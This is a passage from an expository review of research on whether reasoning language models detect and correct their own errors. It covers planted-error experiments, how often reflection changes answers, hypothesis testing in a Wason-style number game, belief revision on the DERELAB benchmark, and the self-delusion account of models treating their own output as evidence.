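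In most cases, the models recovered almost perfectly. After a paragraph about slavery in the United States, one model remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. The most consistently harmful alteration was an error-free paraphrase of the trace up to the cut, written by another model. It reduced expressions of doubt from about 15% of sentences to about 7%. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident tone, often wrote much less, and made more mistakes.

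These results look very different from Yang's, although both studies tested some of the same R1-Distill models. Von Recum and colleagues consider Yang's design less realistic because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. Their design makes recovery easier, since every model could solve the problems and the context usually still contained at least the first tenth of a correct trace. A model that drifted off topic could return to that work, whereas Yang's models had only the user's question.

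Recovery was also less complete than the overall results suggest. When the start of an unrelated trace was planted 10% of the way through a logic puzzle trace, adding "Wait" after it raised the share of puzzles solved by 20.5 percentage points on average. The models had solved all of these puzzles before, so without "Wait" they can have solved no more than about 80% of them. After a wrong step, "Wait" added less than one point, probably because the models already recovered in nearly all cases. Recovering from a wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models.

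### Errors that nobody planted

Yang and colleagues planted errors because it is hard to find, or even define, every unhelpful step in a natural trace. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attempted something close to such a search in *ReasoningFlow*. They divided 1,260 traces into steps and linked each step to the earlier ones it drew on. They used Gemini models to do most of the labeling and to judge whether the steps in math and science traces were correct.

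In three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Many of the unused errors belonged to approaches that the model had abandoned. The models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and the final answer six times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. Corrections therefore helped on average, although the models often replaced steps that were already right.

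A program that flags every wrong step would therefore flag many that do no harm. The figures count individual steps, and one abandoned approach can contain dozens of wrong ones, so they do not imply that a model recovers from four bad beginnings out of five. Among errors that did feed into an answer, around 70% led to a wrong answer. Some errors may also look unused because the labeling missed a link. On a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic links scored 0.65 for agreement with independent human labels, and 0.87 in a later check where people corrected the program's output.

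Yang's experiment, by contrast, puts the error in the main line of reasoning from the start. The model has no earlier approach to go back to, and a complete planted passage often ends with a final answer. Natural traces may seldom look like this, but when they do, errors may be harmful more often than the low overall share suggests.

### Is it a mistake to continue planted text?

If a developer's prefill begins a reply in French, the model should continue in French. A model whose trace begins with a discussion of photosynthesis might likewise treat it as a cue for what to write next. Continuing would then be a way of following instructions, and would reveal little about whether the model can detect its own mistakes. If larger models are better at picking up such cues, this could also explain why they did worse with short irrelevant passages, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

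Some of their results count against this explanation. The user's message still contained the original question, and adding a reminder there to check for mistakes made almost no difference. When the 70-billion-parameter model did mention the change of topic, it described the change as its own misreading of the question. But a model can continue a text without treating it as either an order or a belief, because reasoning about photosynthesis is usually followed by more reasoning about photosynthesis.

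Inserting text from another source can also make a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of sentences inserted into a trace. Some came from the researchers, another model or a different trace. To get the others, the researchers had the model itself continue from the same point many times and chose a sentence with the meaning they wanted. In decision-making scenarios, the model's own sentences had larger and more consistent effects on the outcome. Sentences from elsewhere often seemed out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. They left the next few lines unaffected in 14% to 28% of cases, compared with 7% to 11% for the model's own sentences.

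Macar and colleagues cite Lanham's study as an example of the artificial approach. By this argument, a model may have ignored some of Lanham's planted mistakes because they looked out of place, even though it would have followed a mistake of its own. The same effect may have inflated the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found.

The prefix dominance result avoids both objections because the model wrote those beginnings itself while trying to answer the question. But nobody established what, if anything, was wrong with them. Silver and colleagues suggest combining the advantages of both designs by planting wrong continuations to which the model assigns high probability. They could not do this because the services they used to run the models did not provide the necessary probabilities.

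## What reflection changes in reasoning models

Experiments with planted text test how a model handles a bad start from someone else. A separate claim is that training has taught reasoning models to catch their own errors in the traces they write freely. The usual evidence is an "aha moment", where a model writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", abandons its approach and reaches the right answer another way. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to such passages in traces from R1-Zero, a model they had trained by reinforcement learning.

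Selected examples leave out the traces in which a model writes "Wait" and then repeats itself or abandons a correct answer. A fair test compares the model's answers before and after it reconsiders, across many unselected traces.

### Answers before and after reflection

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers before and after reflection in eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on problems from five math sets, from the fairly easy MATH-500 to the AIME, a difficult American high school competition. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracted every candidate answer from each trace, line by line. The researchers called the text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection and classified it by whether the answers before and after it were correct.

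Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning the model repeated its previous answer, whether right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

In Kang's study, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 7,189 tokens before giving its first answer, and any error it caught along the way could improve that answer. The figures therefore cover only the checking that models do after they have a first answer.

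### How many wrong answers reflection corrects

The 90% figure is weak evidence of how well the models correct themselves, because most of their first answers were right and should have been confirmed. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, each with four candidate answers and so three reflections, and 800 of its first answers are right. If it corrected all 200 wrong answers at the first reflection and never changed a right one, 6.7% of its 3,000 reflections would be corrections and the other 93.3% would be confirmatory.

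The more informative figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. Kang and colleagues do not report it for the eight models, but their accuracy figures give an estimate. With a, r and d again standing for first accuracy, repair rate and damage rate, the gain from reflection is g = (1 − a)r − ad. Dividing by the share of wrong first answers gives

g / (1 − a) = r − d × a / (1 − a).

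The last term cannot be negative, so g / (1 − a) is a lower bound on the repair rate. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 81.2% to 84.7%, a gain of 3.5 points out of a possible 18.8, so it corrected at least 18.6% of its wrong first answers. The table gives this lower bound for all eight models, in percent.

| Model | First answer right, five sets | Final answer right, five sets | Net share of wrong first answers corrected, five sets | Same, MATH-500 | Same, AIME 2024 |
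|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 | 45 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 | 38 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 | 67 | 2 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 | 34 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 | 33 | 9 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 | 50 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 | 67 | 4 |

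Overall, reflection corrected a net 7% to 19% of wrong first answers. The "under 2%" figure is lower because it is a share of all reflections. Results varied much more between problem sets than between models. Reflection corrected about 30% to 67% of wrong first answers on MATH-500, but almost none on AIME 2024.

The true repair rates could be higher, especially for accurate models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had about eight right first answers for every wrong one, so if it changed 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, its true repair rate would be about 8 percentage points higher.

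Errors in extracting answers could have the opposite effect. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the trace appears to begin with a wrong answer that the model later corrects. People who checked 426 extracted answers judged about 6% faulty. On MATH-500, only 5% to 16% of first answers counted as wrong, so faulty extractions could account for many of the apparent corrections. The MATH-500 figures are also based on few cases. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528's 67% represents a net 16 corrections among 24 wrong answers.

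If the contrast between easy and hard problems is real, it has at least two possible explanations. A wrong answer on MATH-500 may be a slip that the model can repair, whereas on the AIME the model may not know how to solve the problem. The models also reflected more on the easier problems, so they had more chances to correct a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024.

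Kang and colleagues also tried saving tokens by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had appeared to add.

### What models learn from reflective traces

Training on long traces with many reflections makes models more accurate, even though the reflections themselves seldom change an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after each of the first six candidate answers and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

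With traces written by Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six answers per trace scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and reflection for 0.3. With traces written by DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflection for 1.15. The researchers suggest that repeated checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem. The models did not write noticeably more before their first answers, so longer checking at that stage probably doesn't explain the improvement.

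The traces in this experiment mostly confirmed right answers, so they were unlikely to teach correction. A second experiment therefore used about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. The researchers varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100% and measured p(F→T), the probability that the next candidate answer is right when the current one is wrong.

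Training on corrective examples made almost no difference to p(F→T), the rate at which the models followed a wrong answer with a right one. For Llama, it was 0.050 with no corrective traces and 0.053 with only corrective ones. For Qwen, it was 0.041 and 0.036.

Tsui's fine-tuning, by contrast, greatly improved Llama's self-correction, but Llama almost never rechecked its work before the fine-tuning and could often recognize the injected errors. In Kang's experiment, all the versions had learned from their training data to recheck. They may have lacked the ability to find the error, which more examples of correction did not provide.

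Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than it improved reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Changes of direction within a trace

Kang's method misses changes of approach that happen before the model has an answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such changes in more than a million traces. Most came from Qwen2.5 1.5B at 20 stages of reinforcement learning on math problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labeled a trace as containing a shift only if it had both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan.

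Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift. The researchers defined an actual "aha moment" more strictly, for a particular problem q at a particular stage of training. Earlier versions of the model must have nearly always failed the problem and seldom changed direction on it. At the current stage, traces with a shift must also do better than traces in general:

P(right | q, shift) − P(right | q) > δ,

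where δ is a chosen threshold. Just 1.79% of the samples met all three conditions.

Traces with a shift were also less accurate. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.57% of them were correct, compared with 16.44% of the others. But this comparison is misleading because about 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a shift. On math, 14.4% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 32.7% of the others. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, at 20.1% compared with 9.6%, but the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for the clue.

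The same control reduced the gap on math from 18 points to about 8, which means that much of the gap arose because the model changed direction more often on hard problems. The rest may have a similar cause, since a model may be more likely to change direction when an attempt is going badly. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call the shifts generally harmful, but their data cannot show whether those traces would have done better without the shifts. *Reasoning Theater*, a study by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that "Wait" and "Aha" points occur in responses where the model is genuinely uncertain.

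Shifts may also be rare partly because of the setup. The math prompt limited responses to 750 tokens, and the labeling covered at most the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was evidently not reasoning as it normally would, since it got only 54.3% of MATH-500 right in traces without a shift, whereas the later R1-0528 reached 98.4% in Kang's tests.

The researchers also prompted a second attempt by adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on math rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. The modelFixed about 23% of its wrong first answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose only because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

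On crosswords, the second attempt corrected 7% of the wrong answers and made 62% of the right ones wrong, but accuracy rose by 0.45 points because over 90% of the first answers had been wrong. Gains were larger when the model's token probabilities indicated uncertainty in its first attempt. A prompt to reconsider may therefore help most when the model is weak and was uncertain of its first answer.

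### Reflections that only affirm

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that only affirm what the model has already written and usually follow a correct step. They found that the first words of these reflections, such as "Wait", tended to have lower probabilities than the first words of other reflections. When they had the model continue several times from the same point, it sometimes rechecked its work and sometimes carried on with the solution.

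A check can confirm a calculation without testing the assumption behind it. In one of their examples, the model has to count the ways to arrange three math books and five English books on a shelf so that each subject stays together. The answer is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440. At one point, the model calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and writes "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is correct, but the factor of 6 is wrong for this question because it includes arrangements that split up the English books.

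To test whether the models needed such reflections, the researchers blocked the word "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. With the best setting for each of five models, responses became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, while average accuracy rose or fell by less than one point. The method also blocks some useful reflections, and it may reduce accuracy more on hard problems. The smallest model's accuracy on the AIME fell from 31.7% to 28.3% at the setting that shortened its responses by 18.7%, but the test had only 30 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

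Other research suggests why removing these passages does so little harm. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina found in *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning* that the probability of an answer often jumps during a trace instead of rising gradually. Much of the text after such a jump may do little to change the answer. Work listed by MATS, an AI safety research program, likewise reports that models can write verification steps that have no effect on their answers.

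### Wrong answers that pass a check

Approving a wrong answer is more serious than rechecking a right one, which only wastes tokens if the verdict stays the same. To find wrong approvals, *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed Qwen3-8B's traces on three kinds of puzzle. A language model labeled each step, for example as a derivation or a check, and a program then tracked what Qwen3-8B had established so far and whether it could still reach a solution.

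In the 24 Game, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model committed 915 times to answers that broke the rules or contradicted its own results, and 67% of these answers had already passed one of its checks, even though solutions are easy to check and the prompt told the model to check them. Across the three puzzles, the model later revised about half of such answers, but only 7% of those revisions followed a failed check.

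The 67% figure still does not measure how good the checks are. The model is less likely to commit to a wrong answer if a check catches it, so the wrong answers it does commit to will often be ones that passed a check. A better measure starts with the faulty derivations and tracks what happened to them. The table shows this in percent for the 24 Game, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles and PlanBench's planning problems.

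| Puzzle | Never checked | Caught by the first later check | Passed by the first later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 44.2 | 24.1 | 31.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 59.1 | 4.7 | 36.2 |
| PlanBench | 40.0 | 30.8 | 29.1 |

When Qwen3-8B checked faulty derivations, it approved about half of them on PlanBench, 57% in the 24 Game and 89% on ZebraLogic. Many other errors persisted because the model never checked them.

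A tendency to approve cannot explain all of this. On ZebraLogic, 92.5% of the model's false verdicts approved something wrong, but on PlanBench, 65.6% rejected something right. Depending on the puzzle, 15% to 31% of the failed traces contained a complete, correct solution that the model did not keep. Repeated checks reversed the earlier verdict less than 5% of the time, but Li and colleagues counted only repeats where nothing relevant had changed, so a consistent model should give the same verdict. The results come from one model family and puzzles whose rules a program can apply.

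### Reflection on an open-ended task

Puzzles and math problems have answers that a model can try to verify. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) instead used a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write four trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without reusing published items. In a well-known item from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

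Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected to it. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders. The original model then had to explain each failure and write advice for itself before trying again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

The models revised only failed answers, as in Huang's runs with the answer key, so the score could not fall. If every failed question had the same 23% chance of success on a second attempt, the share of correct answers would rise to 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 41%, without any useful reflection. Simply asking for another attempt worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

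However, the gain depended on the version of the task. When the models had to invent questions, the share of valid ones rose from 17% to 28%, slightly less than this simple calculation predicts. When they could adapt existing trick questions, it rose from 29% to 60%, more than the predicted 49%. Reflection may therefore have helped when the models had existing material to choose from. The five reasoning models gained about 22 points on average, the same as the other three.

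When a second attempt failed, 85.4% of the time it failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were so common that 74.7% would have matched even if the failures had been randomly distributed among the retries. The difference of about 11 points is evidence that models tended to repeat their particular mistakes, but this tendency was much weaker than it appears from the 85.4% figure alone.

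In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area each day, reasoning that it was widely shared and not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The riddle is actually one of the test's original questions. When asked to try again, o4-mini submitted the same riddle with the same justification.

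## Testing a hypothesis: do models look for evidence against it?

A model that rereads its own answer has no new evidence to consider, but confirmation bias in the strict sense concerns cases where evidence is available. A biased investigator may choose tests unlikely to contradict the current guess, or run a good test and then discount the result. Researchers have looked for both faults in language models.

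### Choosing tests in a guessing game

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's number task. A model saw three numbers that fitted a hidden rule and guessed the rule. Then, for 45 rounds, it proposed three numbers of its own, learned whether they fitted, and guessed again. The 16 hidden rules, such as "all negative" and "contains a prime", came in groups of four, and each starting set fitted all four rules in its group, so a sensible first guess could easily be wrong.

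Each model played 80 games. A program checked whether each test fitted the model's latest guess, stopping when the model first guessed the rule. The researchers reported the ratio of tests that contradicted the guess to tests that fitted it, which the table converts to a percentage of all tests. The last two columns show success with two prompts, discussed below, that encourage wider testing.

| Model | Tests contradicting the guess (%) | Rules found (%) | Rules found, opposites prompt (%) | Rules found, two-rule prompt (%) |
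|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 42 | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 33 | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 13 | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 16 | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 12 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
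| QwQ-32B | 27 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 73 | 78 | 78 |

Every model mostly proposed tests that fitted its guess. GPT-4o found nine rules in 80 games, all with its first guess, so its tests never led it from a wrong guess to the right rule.

Models that contradicted their guesses more often tended to find more rules, but ability explains part of this. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode raised its success at all three sizes, even though a smaller share of its tests then contradicted its guess. Some of the contradicting tests with thinking mode off may have been accidents, since a model that answers without working through the problem can propose numbers that break its own rule. Comparing games played by the same model also gives mixed results. Four of the six reasoning models had a higher ratio of contradicting tests in the games they solved than in the games they failed, and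 the other two had a lower ratio.

### When a fitting test can refute the guess

In Wason's task, the rule was "increasing numbers". People who guessed "up by two" could refute that guess only by testing a sequence that didn't fit it, such as 2-4-7.

Klayman and Ha (1987) pointed out in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that this depends on the hidden rule. In the next table, the guess stays "up by two" while the rule changes.

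| Test | Fits the guess? | Answer if the rule is "increasing" | Answer if the rule is "three even numbers" | Answer if the rule is "consecutive even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-8-10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1-3-5 | Yes | Yes | No: guess refuted | No: guess refuted |
| 2-4-7 | No | Yes: guess refuted | No | No |
| 4-6-2 | No | No | Yes: guess refuted | No |

The guess is narrower than "increasing", overlaps with "three even numbers" and is broader than "consecutive even numbers". The investigator usually doesn't know which of these relationships the guess has to the true rule.

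Klayman and Ha therefore asked which kind of test is more likely to expose a wrong guess. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule and h the share that fit the guess. Let f₊ be the chance that a test which fits the guess refutes it, and f₋ the chance that a test outside the guess does. Then

f₊ = 1 − t/h + f₋(1 − h)/h.

If the guess covers about as many cases as the rule (h = t), this becomes f₊ = f₋(1 − t)/t. Fitting tests are then more likely than non-fitting ones to refute a wrong guess whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases.

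Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory predicts that a particular 100 people have it, but only 50 of those do. Examining one of those 100 people has a 50% chance of showing that the theory is wrong. Examining one of the other 900 has less than a 6% chance, because only 50 of them have the disease. Klayman and Ha argue that most real investigations concern something uncommon, like this disease, so testing cases that fit a guess is often a good strategy.

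The assumption of equal size does not hold in Wason's task. About one in six sets of three numbers is increasing, but very few go up by exactly two, so f₊ is zero and f₋ is about one in six. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a version of the task for language models that uses word meanings instead of numbers, also relies on guesses that are narrower than the rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's argument, but reply that the hidden rules in their own study are generally broad. The rules vary widely, however: "at least one odd number" covers seven eighths of all possible sets, while "all cube numbers" covers fewer than one in 10,000. If the hidden rule is "all cube numbers", almost any test that fits a broader guess will refute that guess, yet the researchers' ratio counts the test as confirmatory. The ratio measures which tests the models preferred, but not how many of those tests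 were poor choices.

A model's success also depends on whether it generates the right rule as a candidate. QwQ-32B found 76% of the rules about number properties, such as primes, but only 7% of the rules about signs. To control for this, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 equally likely rules and allowed only four tests. Contradicting tests still correlated with success (rank correlation 0.34). But when the opposites prompt raised the share of contradicting tests from 50% to 67% in the 32-billion-parameter model, success rose only from 77% to 79%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 47% to 66% and success stayed at 79%.

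That is roughly what Klayman and Ha's argument would predict. With 12 equally likely rules, the most informative test is one that fits about half of them, whether or not it fits the current guess. Jhaveri and colleagues instead suggest that this version was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

### Prompts and training for better tests

Both prompts come from research on people. The opposites prompt instructs the model to pick a feature of the last example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The two-rule prompt labels sets "DAX" if they fit the rule and "MED" if they don't, and instructs the model to find the rule for each label.

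For the six reasoning models, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two prompts. For the five models without reasoning, success rose by about 6 percentage points with the opposites prompt and fell by about 6 with the two-rule prompt, and neither prompt significantly changed how often they contradicted their guesses. A model may be unable to follow such advice when it answers in only a few tokens.

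The gains may not come only from more contradicting tests. The opposites prompt raised QwQ-32B's success by 9 points but barely changed its ratio of contradicting tests. The advice to vary one feature at a time may help by itself. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which people did much better with the DAX and MED labels, even though they made fewer tests outside their guess. The participants treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it, which also tested the first rule.

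To make the improvement permanent, the researchers then fine-tuned models on 72,000 tests that Qwen3 models had proposed under the opposites prompt, along with the reasoning behind them, so that the models would produce such tests without the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter model's success rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 61% it had reached with the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rose from 21% to 35% when it was trained on its own prompted tests, a gain just short of statistical significance. Training it on the larger model's prompted tests raised its success to 59%. Training it on tests the larger model had proposed without the opposites prompt also raised its success, to 44%, so part of the gain to 59% came from imitating a stronger model.

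The training carried over to a different game, in which a machine turns on when certain objects are placed on it and the player must work out which objects matter and how they combine. The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, while the smaller model's rose by only 2 points.

The training also helped with math. When the model answered a competition problem incorrectly, it was told so and could try again up to five times. With these retries, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems after the training, up from 33% before, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. The larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

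These math results involve external feedback, and the score counts a problem as solved if any of the six attempts was right. This scoring favors a model that varies its attempts. Varying attempts is useful after a failure, but it does not show that the model became better at noticing its own errors.

### A first belief and the reasoning that follows

A model can also favor an answer before it has written any reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this by recording the probability that a model gave each option when it had to answer a multiple-choice question directly. They treated these probabilities as the model's belief and measured its strength by their entropy,

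H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i and n is the number of options. H is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. A model that gives one of five options a probability of 96% and the others 1% each has an H of about 0.14.

The researchers then split the model's work into two stages: writing the reasoning R for a question Q, and using it to choose an answer A. In symbols, P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R). A belief could affect either stage. To separate the two effects, they had four larger models vote on which option the written reasoning supported.

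The main analysis used Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When its initial belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning, with more about the supported answer and less about why the other options were wrong. This reasoning was also more likely to support the option the model initially favored. The content of the reasoning had less effect on the final answer when the belief was strong, so confidently wrong answers tended to stay wrong. OLMo2-7B, which had weaker beliefs, showed some of these patterns less clearly.

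In a further test, Mistral and OLMo each received the other's reasoning on questions where that reasoning contradicted their own direct answer. Depending on the model and question set, they adopted the other model's conclusion 38% to 51% of the time when their own belief was strong, and 57% to 83% of the time when it was weak.

These correlations show that the direct answer predicts what reasoning the model will write and how it will use that reasoning, but not that the belief causes the reasoning to go wrong. An easy question can produce a confident direct answer, a short explanation and agreement between the two without any bias. On a hard question, the same gap in the model's knowledge can cause the same mistake in both the direct answer and the reasoning. Wan and colleagues also calculated most of the correlations from averages over many questions, which usually makes them look stronger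 than they are for single questions.

Exchanging the reasoning between models comes closer to an experiment, because each model reads text it did not write. But the researchers could not assign strong or weak beliefs at random, and a model with good reason to be confident should resist a contrary argument more. To establish bias, they would need to show that the models resisted more than their actual accuracy justified, as Kumaran's comparison with Bayes' rule did for advice.

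Wan and colleagues also use models' prior beliefs to explain why written reasoning helps more on some tasks than others. Written reasoning raised Mistral's score on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3% but lowered its CommonsenseQA score from 71.1% to 69.0%. They argue that prior beliefs can more easily determine the answer to everyday questions. OLMo, however, gained 14 points on CommonsenseQA, which they attribute to its weaker beliefs. This explanation is hard to test with only three models, because a result can be attributed to either the task or the strength of the model's beliefs.

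The effect of supplying facts is more direct evidence. On a set of 229 questions that depend on unstated facts, reasoning added 3.5 points to Mistral's score without the facts in the prompt and 7.4 points with them. Llama 3 8B showed a similar increase, but OLMo's gain from reasoning shrank slightly. Supplying facts may reduce the influence of a prior belief, but it also gives the model better material to reason with.

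### Changing a conclusion when the evidence changes

*DERELAB*, the benchmark on which GPT-5.1 often kept an outdated prediction, tests how models weigh evidence they did not choose. Its conversations are about made-up things with invented names, so models cannot rely on remembered facts, and they use general rules that allow exceptions. For example, if heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy, block A is presumably on the table until a later message makes it an exception. After each new fact, the model says whether the conclusion holds, and a program supplies the correct answer.

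The measure of bias is the model's accuracy after supporting evidence minus its accuracy after undermining evidence, counting only turns where its previous answer was "yes". The benchmark's two kinds of task are default reasoning, which uses chains of general rules as in the block example, and inheritance, where members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

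| Model | Default: supporting | Default: undermining | Inheritance: supporting | Inheritance: undermining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 89.9 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |

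The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task that the researchers could test. Its size ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-32B with thinking on to 93.5 points for GPT-5.1 with default reasoning.

A model could show a large gap without preferring its own conclusion. After supporting evidence, it usually only has to repeat "yes", while after undermining evidence it has to work out a different answer. A model that could not follow the rules and just repeated itself would therefore show a large gap too. The measure also leaves out the reverse case, in which a model has said "no" and new evidence supports "yes", so it cannot distinguish reluctance to change from a general tendency to say "yes".

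In default reasoning, the models also had to label each new fact as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the weakening facts but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. *DERELAB* describes this as a model identifying evidence against a conclusion without changing its answer.

Another of its results complicates this reading. In conversations where the correct answer had changed by the end, GPT-5-mini gave its outdated first answer only 2% of the time. One possible explanation is that it often moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the benchmark expected "no", which would count as an error but not as keeping its first answer. "Unknown" would even be reasonable in some cases, since knowing that block A is an exception does not reveal where it is.

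The order of the questions also matters. The models normally said whether the conclusion held before they labeled the evidence. When the researchers reversed this order for six models, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labeling undermining facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4% with thinking off. Much of their apparent understanding had therefore depended on answering the other question first. The bias stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five models, including one that had shown none in the original order. The reversed test did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the two models with the largest mismatch between label and answer.

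Extended thinking cut Qwen3-32B's bias from 67 points to 0.8 on default reasoning and from 29.5 to 6.5 on inheritance. Other reasoning models can still show this bias, as GPT-5-mini did with a 67-point gap on default reasoning. In Jhaveri's game, turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B lowered the share of tests that contradicted its guess from 33% to 12%. Longer reasoning seems to help this model use contrary evidence when it gets it, but not to look for it.

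## When a model treats its own output as evidence

Several experiments have found that models become more confident in an answer, or less likely to correct it, when the context presents it as their own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a DeepMind report, offers a possible explanation. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and what people write is often evidence, because they may know things that the text doesn't mention. When a model writes the text itself, it has no such extra knowledge to draw on. If it still reads its own words the way it learned to read other people's, it mistakes its own output for evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

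### The prize and the frog

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find. The model correctly learns from the records that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. It predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ.

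Now the model has to choose a box itself. It samples from its predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. If it treats this pick like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if the coin had landed the other way, but it will find the frog half the time.

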